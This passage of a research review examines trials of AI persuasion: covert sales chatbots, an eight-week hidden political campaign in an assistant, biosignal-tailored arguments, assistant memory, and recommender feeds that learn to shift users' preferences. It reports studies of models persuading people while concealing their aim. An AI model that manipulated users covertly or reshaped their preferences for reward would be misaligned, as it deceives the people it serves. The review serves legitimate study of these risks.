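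A continuous record could also supply arguments that no stranger could make. An assistant might tell Layla that she slept better in the weeks when she exercised, which would probably persuade her more than a general claim about exercise and sleep. That would widen the gap in persuasiveness between the best argument for her and a generic one. None of these trials gave a model enough information to make such arguments.

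The trials may also underestimate the value of personal information because models given no personal data could still learn about participants during the conversation. Participants explained their views over several turns, so including a written explanation in the model's instructions may have added little to what the conversation soon provided.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) provides some support for this. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. The researchers gave four models the transcripts and the participants' initial beliefs, and asked them to predict how much each belief had changed. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.46, and at 0.45 when it also had each person's demographic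 details and personality scores. Only DeepSeek improved noticeably with this added data, from 0.38 to 0.42.

Using personal data badly can make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people about a fictional city's plan to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the risks, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but it told some people that it would use their background to explain the arguments, and added analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. This tailored version lowered people's confidence in the experts by about seven points less than the plain version did, on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding praise and emojis to the tailored version closed most of this gap, but still made it no more persuasive than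 the plain one.

The analogies made the answers about 21 words longer and added nothing about flood barriers, so they may have diluted the argument. Announcing the tailoring may also have made people suspicious. The study is therefore better evidence about clumsy personalisation than about an assistant that uses what it knows without mentioning it. The tailoring made no detectable difference to people's decisions either. In every version, more than half of those who first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

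Yazan and colleagues also describe a series of political trials that shows how easily researchers can credit personal data with an effect it may not have. In the first three, all participants got personalised answers, and an analysis afterwards identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. In a fourth, the researchers added a group without personalised answers and found no significant difference between the groups.

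### Hidden signals from the body

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a virtual-reality experiment, came closest of these trials to continuous capture. It gave a chatbot information that people had not chosen to share and could hardly have withheld. Each of the 24 participants wore a headset and had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions on subjects such as education and social media.

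The headset measured heart rate once a second and pupil size 120 times a second. In two of the conversations, the software calculated how much each had varied since the chatbot's last message, and gave the model the results and the person's resting averages. The model also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. In the other two conversations, it had neither the signals nor these instructions. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through the session.

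Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. This is a large difference in how persuasive the conversations felt, but the difference in how far opinions moved was smaller. Across all four conversations, opinions moved an estimated 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's view on a seven-point scale when it had the signals, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about one point. People moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

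Someone can find an argument impressive and still reject it. One participant said the chatbot's points were quite valid but had not changed their mind, because they already had a very strong opinion. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask people to rate messages, including most of those by Matz and colleagues.

After participants learned about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in felt persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33 and was no longer significant. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness, boredom or something else may have caused the fall. The effect on participants' opinions did not clearly shrink, but 24 people are too few to rule out a change. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

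It is also unclear whether the signals made the chatbot more persuasive. With the signals and the extra instructions, it asked fewer questions and made more direct statements. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. Perhaps people found the more assertive style convincing regardless of their heart activity. In a preliminary test, judges rarely saw signs of emotional adaptation when the model had only the instructions, so the signals did affect what it wrote. But the judges were not looking for assertiveness. A better comparison would have kept the instructions and given the model another person's signals.

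The experiment is therefore weak evidence that bodily signals make a system more persuasive, but it is more worrying than the results for demographic facts because, unlike age, heart rate changes during the day and may reveal when a person is under stress. A system could use this to decide when to press an argument, which is closer to the late offer that reaches Layla when she is tired.

### The bookshop

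*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the clearest demonstration that a chatbot can influence people without a detailed profile. Salvi, who also led the debate study, and his colleagues asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books that came up, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

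The first group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the second group, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally. In the third, it was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The fourth group used the same persuasive chatbot, but saw a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In the fifth, the chatbot was instructed to persuade people without letting them notice.

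Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
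| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot format alone made little difference. The large increase came when the model was told to sell, and all five models were about equally good at selling.

Disclosure helped people notice the promotion but did little to protect them from it. The warning and labels reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. Even a 12-point fall would leave the chatbot far more effective than the search page. The researchers also tested the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one. In one of the earlier studies by Matz and colleagues, telling people that an AI had tailored the advertisements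 to personality also made no significant difference.

Hiding the aim reduced sales more than disclosing it did. To stay unnoticed, the models toned down their sales talk, and they sold about 20 points less than when they persuaded freely, though still far more than the neutral chatbot. Under the hidden-influence account, the covert version is the clearest case of manipulation and the labelled one may not be manipulation at all, yet the labelled one changed more choices. Both would count as manipulation under Klenk's test, because the model chose its words only to make the sale.

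The stakes were low, so the findings might not carry over to choices about a mortgage or a medical treatment. After choosing a book, participants could swap it for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that persuasion had created real conviction. The rates may also mean that many participants didn't much care which book they got, which would make them easy to steer. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasive conditions.

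### Why no profile was needed

The chatbots in the bookshop had no record of their customers' lives, and the software picked the sponsored books without regard to anyone's tastes. The chatbots succeeded largely because they controlled the comparison, and they didn't need to know much about a customer to describe one book warmly and the other four briefly. In the freely persuasive version, they wrote about 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and were far more likely to add warnings or reservations to the rivals. Customers were most likely to choose sponsored books in conversations where the chatbots most played down the alternatives. The researchers did not vary these tactics at random, so they can't be sure which ones caused the choices.

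The customers also told the chatbot what they wanted. The models often linked sponsored books to the customer's interests, and customers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models did this more. A request for a funny novel to read on holiday may give a model enough personal data to make its recommendation sound personal.

A stored profile might increase this effect, because a real shop could use it to choose which book to promote to each customer and when, whereas the experiment promoted books at random. But a rule that made the assistant forget everything about Layla between conversations would not have prevented the increase from 27% to 61%, which came from an instruction to sell. Preventing that would require limits on the assistant's goals, such as keeping its recommendations separate from the company's sales targets.

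## Trials of assistants used for days and weeks

Participants in most persuasion trials are paid to have one conversation on a subject the researchers chose. People who use an assistant daily have many more conversations with it, and usually choose the subject themselves. A few trials lasting from five days to eight weeks have begun to show what difference this makes, and two also tested what happens when the assistant remembers earlier conversations.

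### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a company could change its users' politics by secretly altering a chatbot's instructions. The researchers built a service that worked much like ChatGPT and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, to get them used to the assistant. People who already used another assistant could bring a document describing their preferences.

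The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 users, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Another 1,106 used the assistant without these instructions. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

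The covert instructions allowed the assistant to mention basic income only if a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could do so at most once per conversation and had to make its case in a sentence or two. For example, if Layla asked for help with a budget between jobs, it might add that some people favour a guaranteed income for such periods, and that this would help her look for the right job. A second model checked for mentions that seemed forced, and the software cut those in the last paragraph of a reply.

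Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday conversations. They paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention.

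Many of these mentions were hardly persuasive. When arguing against basic income, the assistant often began by acknowledging its benefits. Only 44% of the covert group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued the intended side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person over eight weeks.

### Compared with one open conversation

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
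|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Estimated change in votes | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences about basic income | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

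The open conversation changed opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion. The covert effect was statistically significant on the researchers' preregistered one-sided test, but its true size could be from almost zero to 0.07. Weekly surveys, which included only one of the final survey's three questions, showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

To estimate the change in votes, the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote for it in an imaginary referendum. The estimate for the covert condition was a gain of one point, which could decide a close election, but the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

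The comparison favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas people in the covert group might have last read about basic income weeks before the survey, and such effects fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the effect of an AI's arguments fell from 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation to 1.9, about 14% of its original size, when the researchers contacted people again. In the large political trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded to between 14% and 40% of its original size, it would be between 0.05 and 0.14 standard deviations, which is still larger than the covert effect but no longer ten times as large.

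Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

### Why the covert effect was so small

A shortage of openings explains part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of meeting the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the assistant influenced only the people who met the argument, its average effect on them was

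0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is twice the overall figure but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. An assistant would also have fewer openings on most other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

The argument was also diluted. Someone who wants help with a budget may barely notice two sentences about government policy, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with factual claims. Velez and colleagues offer more evidence that the message was weak. They used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest,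 but they were no more persuaded.

This test is weak because the two groups differed by only about one conversation. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the first group would have moved 0.03 standard deviations further than the second. The experiment was too small to detect that difference.

The models could persuade people. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, one open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the service's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, which users could also choose.

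Covert instructions could also change opinions when people spent a whole conversation on the subject. In a pilot during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It had secret instructions to argue to some of them that social media was good for mental health, and it gave others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant.

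The pilot doesn't show that the instructions about basic income were strong enough, because the social media instructions were more forceful. The social media instructions did not limit the assistant to one mention, and they told it to steer web searches towards favourable evidence. The basic income instructions asked the assistant to be brief, so the effects of dilution and weak instructions are hard to separate in this trial.

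Resistance probably explains little of why the covert assistant changed fewer minds than the open conversation. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the other groups did and used it as often. The open conversation also had a far more obvious aim, yet it changed many more minds. A company might still avoid pushing harder for fear of losing users.

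### What a fuller record or a commercial aim would change

The assistant in this trial knew which side to argue and whatever preferences people brought with them, but could do little else to tailor its case. The researchers did not test a version without this information, so the trial does not show how much personal data helps. A total-context assistant could find ways to persuade the user in material they never typed into a chat, such as an email about redundancy or a higher rent bill. It could also start the conversation itself, at a time when the user was worried about money.

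A fuller record might also make covert persuasion harder to detect. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could repeatedly send a chatbot the same prompts and check whether its answers become more political. This works best when everyone who sends the same prompt should get roughly the same answer. If every answer depends on a private record, auditors would need test accounts with realistic histories, and might still miss instructions that apply only to certain people.

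The weak result for basic income is poor evidence that covert selling would fail. An assistant has more chances to promote a product than a political opinion, because someone who asks it which shoes to buy has already raised the subject. Surveys cited by Salvi and colleagues suggest that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. In their bookshop experiment, even the chatbot that hid its aim sold sponsored books at nearly twice the rate of an ordinary search page. The effect of a sales pitch also only has to last until the customer pays, whereas a change in political opinion has to last until election day.

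### Five days with and without memory

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested personalisation more directly in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026). They asked people to talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days, on topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained friendship. The results cover the 992 people who finished all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

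Participants first filled in a long survey about their personality, life events, hobbies and circumstances. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the assistant. The first had no personal information and forgot every session, the second had a summary of the person's previous sessions, and the third had a summary of their survey answers. Participants rated both personalised versions as much better informed about them than the first.

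Perceived closeness to the assistant rose by about 0.19 standard deviations per session in all three groups, with no detectable difference in the rate between them. People also found every version more useful and competent as the days passed. Every group used an assistant, so some of the rise may have come from getting used to the study or from the change of topic each day.

After the last session, participants did a task meant to measure over-reliance. The assistant suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and the researchers told participants that a bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept more of the impossible suggestions.

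Memory did seem to make a difference in two further analyses. The memory group accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation (*p* = 0.03), though accepting a good suggestion is not a mistake. The number of personal details people revealed also rose faster with memory (*p* = 0.01), although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. Both results are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. If the result on personal details holds up, remembering what people have said would encourage them to say more, and the record would grow faster without anyone noticing.

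After the first session, personalisation appeared to have made people less inclined to take the assistant's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the survey. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may have been reactance, the urge to push back against something that feels intrusive. An assistant that seems to know a person before they have built rapport could come across as presumptuous.

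This explanation doesn't fit the memory group, because the assistant had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers point out in a footnote that both personalised versions had extra instructions about how to tailor their answers, which may have made the advice less appealing. The gap for the survey group roughly halved over the five days. People may have got used to the assistant knowing about them, or they may have got used to an awkward style. These results are also exploratory.

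The model had instructions to use only what people had told it and not to speculate about them. The trial therefore did not test the kind of inference that Stanford's systems make from screenshots, or any use of email, calendars or browsing history.

### A month with a friendlier assistant

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British participants to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make its personality anything from cold and formal to warm, humorous and eager for a relationship. They also randomly varied whether people discussed personal or political subjects, and whether the model had summaries of earlier conversations.

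Memory again had little effect on people's views of the assistant or their wellbeing, although they noticed it. Asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, people with the memory version gave an average score of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for people without it. But memory made no detectable difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the assistant, or to their wellbeing. On 100-point scales, it made the assistant seem about three points more like a friend than a tool, and AI in general seem 4.5 points more conscious.

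The assistant's manner had a larger effect. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 14 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones for seeming like a friend. They also rated them 13 points higher for remembering people, even when the assistants had no memory. A warm assistant can therefore give people the impression that it knows them without keeping any record of them.

The effects of warmth also changed over the month. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. People grew sadder over the month when each week's conversations ended, and their sadness increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had used these versions were also more interested in future AI companionship, although they were no better off emotionally or socially.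 A one-session trial would have shown that people liked the friendlier assistant, but it would have missed most of the other effects.

Even after a month, the differences were modest. Interest in future AI companionship, for example, was about six points higher on a 100-point scale. The researchers also had participants discuss moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the assistant every week to see whether the assistant influenced them. They left those results for a separate paper.

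### Whether people follow the advice

Even a short conversation with an assistant can affect what someone does. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

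For half of the people with a problem, the model had their personal details and their answers to questions about the problem. This raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger with an assistant that remembers hundreds of conversations. It might also level off quickly if most of the benefit comes from knowing the basic facts of the problem.

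The result seems to conflict with DeepMind's finding that personalisation made people less inclined to take advice, but DeepMind asked about advice straight after each session, whereas Luettgau and colleagues asked weeks later what people had done. Luettgau and colleagues also gave the model details of the problem under discussion, while much of DeepMind's survey was unrelated to that day's topic. Those details may have made the advice more practical, in which case the extra compliance is a benefit of personal data and not a sign of manipulation.

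Still, people did not seem to become more careful when more was at stake. Over 60% reported following advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes, though some may have exaggerated to please the researchers. Following the advice did not clearly help them. At the follow-up, people who had discussed a problem were doing no better than those who had talked about hobbies. Among those who had discussed a problem, the ones whose assistant had their details were doing slightly better than the rest.

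### From weeks to years

The trials make it unlikely that access to past conversations alone gives an assistant much more influence over most people within a few weeks. Whether small effects add up over years depends on how fast they fade. Suppose an assistant pushes someone's opinion by the same amount, *a*, every week, and each push keeps a fraction *r* of its strength from one week to the next. After *n* weeks, the total effect is

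*a* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

In the social media pilot, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 in three weeks, which gives an *r* of about 0.84. At that rate, the total effect levels off at about six times the weekly push and reaches three quarters of that maximum in eight weeks. Years of the campaign about basic income would then have achieved only about a third more than the first eight weeks. This estimate is rough, because 40% of the covert group never saw a mention, many of the others first saw one in the last three weeks, and changes in opinion on the two subjects may fade at different rates.

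Over several years, *a* and *r* would probably change too. An assistant could learn which appeals work on a person, and the person might come to rely on it more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that after three weeks with a flattering assistant, people were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. If someone stops asking friends for advice, those friends are less likely to notice when the assistant's advice is bad. But people may also get bored with an assistant or switch to another.

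If an assistant persuades Layla to take out a loan or leave her job, the consequences remain even if she changes her mind a week later. The average change in opinion would not show these consequences, so a long trial would have to record what people did.

Long trials are also difficult to run, because people drop out and those who stay may be the ones who like the assistant. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) contains four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italians, but 2,644 people had registered. Companies that run assistants could do long trials more easily. With users' consent, they could turn memory off for a randomly chosen group for a year, then compare this group with users who kept memory on, looking at what they bought, which advice they followed and how much they revealed.

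## What recommender feeds did to their users

Experiments like this already exist for social media feeds. Like a total-context assistant, a feed models people from their behaviour and uses the model to choose what they see. Feeds have done this for much longer, so researchers have been able to change them for thousands of people over weeks or months and measure the results.

### How a feed ranks posts

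Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes how Instagram orders posts. The software gathers posts from the accounts a person follows, and a small model narrows them to about 700. Other models predict whether the person will, for example, share each post in a private message, look at it for a long time or skip it. The software then scores about 500 posts and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top.

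The order depends on how much each reaction counts. Suppose a feed counts one reply as ten likes. Layla has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.2 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.3. She has a 5% chance of liking a post that insults the party she votes for and a 4% chance of replying angrily, so that post scores 0.05 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.45. The feed shows her the insult first, even if she would rather not have seen it.

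### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of experiments. The best known, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), gave some volunteers a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. Others kept the usual ranked feed.

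*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the change raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. People also spent much less time on both platforms. But their political knowledge, views on issues and hostility towards the other party (affective polarization) did not change significantly.

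Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed all reshared posts, which reduced how much political news people saw but did not detectably change polarization. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users, but this had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

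Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academics, said in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) that they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months may have been too short, or the platforms may already have had their effect over many years. People also get information from other sources. Iyer adds that the friends of someone with a chronological feed still had ranked feeds, so they could pass on posts the algorithm had promoted.

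### The dispute over the control group

The ranked feed itself changed during the experiment because Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in this period. They object that readers of the experiment's results could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

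Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Suppose the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall in the ranked feed and did not affect the chronological one. Without them, the difference would have been

1 − (1 − 0.409) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 22%

By this rough estimate, the normal algorithm still reduced untrustworthy content, but only about half as much. However, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment.

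The objection also weakens the finding on attitudes. For more than half of the three months, the experiment may have compared a chronological feed with an unusually careful algorithm, so it could have missed any harm the normal algorithm causes. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the change publicly but the researchers had not discussed it much. Wagner considered the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence.

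### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran a later experiment without a platform's help, described in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They wrote a browser extension that reordered the feed on X (formerly Twitter) as people used it. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party.

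The 1,256 participants kept their usual feed for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while the control groups' feeds did not change. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving the hostile posts down made these feelings 2.1 degrees warmer than in the control group, and adding more made them 2.5 degrees colder. The true effects could be from almost zero to about twice these estimates.

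Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison makes the effects sound more lasting than the evidence supports, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and sad while using the feed, but not in the final survey.

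About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and neither change made a significant difference to how much time they spent on the platform or how often they liked or reposted posts. A company might therefore be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing much business, although the experiment could have missed a small loss. The model judged posts by their text alone, so it didn't need a profile of the reader to move them down. A profile might have increased the effect, but the researchers did not test this.

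### Switching the algorithm on at X

Most people in the Meta experiments had used a ranked feed for years before the researchers took it away. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning a ranked feed off and turning one on. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and 24% of the participants were using the chronological one before the experiment. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier's team randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks.

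Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index of all the questions about policies and current events, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

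Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. This part of the experiment had about three times as many people, so it would probably have detected an effect of the same size.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts they would still see if they switched back to the chronological feed. When the researchers checked what these people's chronological feeds would have contained by the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was nine points higher.

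This could also explain the results on Facebook, where people with a chronological feed still saw posts from the accounts they had followed over the years. But people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently from those who keep the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Another platform or owner might also promote different views.

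### What people click on and what they want

A ranked feed might show people angry posts because people enjoy such posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user, for every post, whether they wanted to see more like it.

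The posts Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. People rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted from political posts.

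Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the posts each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for could therefore make a feed more one-sided. However, the researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and a platform with more to choose from could offer civil posts from the other side.

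A platform can follow its users' stated wishes without hurting its business. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts can keep users coming back. But people click far more often than they answer surveys, so companies have much more data about clicks.

### Why a system may gain by changing its user

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its users as they are, or by changing them so that they become easier to predict.

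Suppose a video service can show Layla either a boxing lesson or the first episode of a gossip series. She is a little more likely to finish the lesson. But if she watches the episode, she will probably want to know what happens next, so the service can more easily choose a video for her tomorrow.

| Today's video | Chance she finishes it | Chance she finishes tomorrow's best choice | Expected videos finished |
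|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing lesson | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Gossip series | 50% | 80% | 1.3 |

A system that earns a reward only for today's video will choose the lesson. If tomorrow's video counts equally, the gossip wins. If tomorrow's reward has a weight *w* compared with today's, the gossip wins whenever

0.5 + 0.8*w* > 0.6 + 0.6*w*

which is the same as *w* > 0.5. The system doesn't need to understand what a preference is or intend to change one, because training simply favours whichever choices earn more in total.

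The calculation also leaves out whether the change is good for Layla. A first Spanish lesson could have the same numbers as the gossip, and a year later she might be glad the service showed it to her.

An obvious precaution is to reward the system only for immediate results. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a simple game where one of two actions loses half a point now but adds a full point at the next step. A standard learning algorithm that counted only immediate reward almost always avoided that action. The researchers then trained several copies at once and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. With this added selection, the programs often gave up points now for points later, even though each still learned only from immediate reward.

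A company might create such a layer without noticing. If it tries ten versions of a feed for a month and keeps the most successful, it could favour one that changes its users, even if each version is designed only to get the next click.

### Experiments with simulated users

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing people an article always made them more interested in its topic. The second layer of selection made the recommender more accurate, but also made users' interests change faster and further. The researchers tried moving each program between copies of the environment so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

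Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to see. Users with particular tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy. The researchers scored the items users chose both by their tastes at the time and by their initial tastes.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes |
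|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Rewarded over time | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Rewarded over time, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The recommender rewarded over time did best by the usual measure, but its users ended up with things their original selves would not have valued at all. Even the recommender that counted only the next choice changed people's tastes somewhat.

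The penalty also gave credit for items that suited the user's original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items. This reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but few companies would accept willingly. The penalty could also discourage good changes. If a music service introduced Layla to jazz and she came to love it, her original tastes would count against the recommendation. The researchers acknowledge this problem and don't want a system that keeps people's preferences fixed.

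Neither simulation is evidence that real feeds have learned to change people to make them easier to satisfy. Krueger and colleagues built the changes in interests into their simulation, and Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which a recommender would act on the incentive. Carroll's group wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

The experiments with people show that feeds can change feelings, some opinions and which accounts people follow. But they don't show that X's algorithm promoted activists to make users easier to predict. The average post in X's ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in its chronological feed, so the algorithm may just have favoured posts that were already popular.

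The incentive is realistic, because some companies reward their systems for later results. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta on training recommenders this way, and one of Instagram's models predicts whether the first post will keep someone in the feed for the rest of the session. A company could test whether such training changes people by randomly giving some users a feed trained on immediate reward and others a feed trained on long-term reward. After several months, it could show both groups the same random posts and compare how varied and predictable their choices were.

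### What carries over to an assistant

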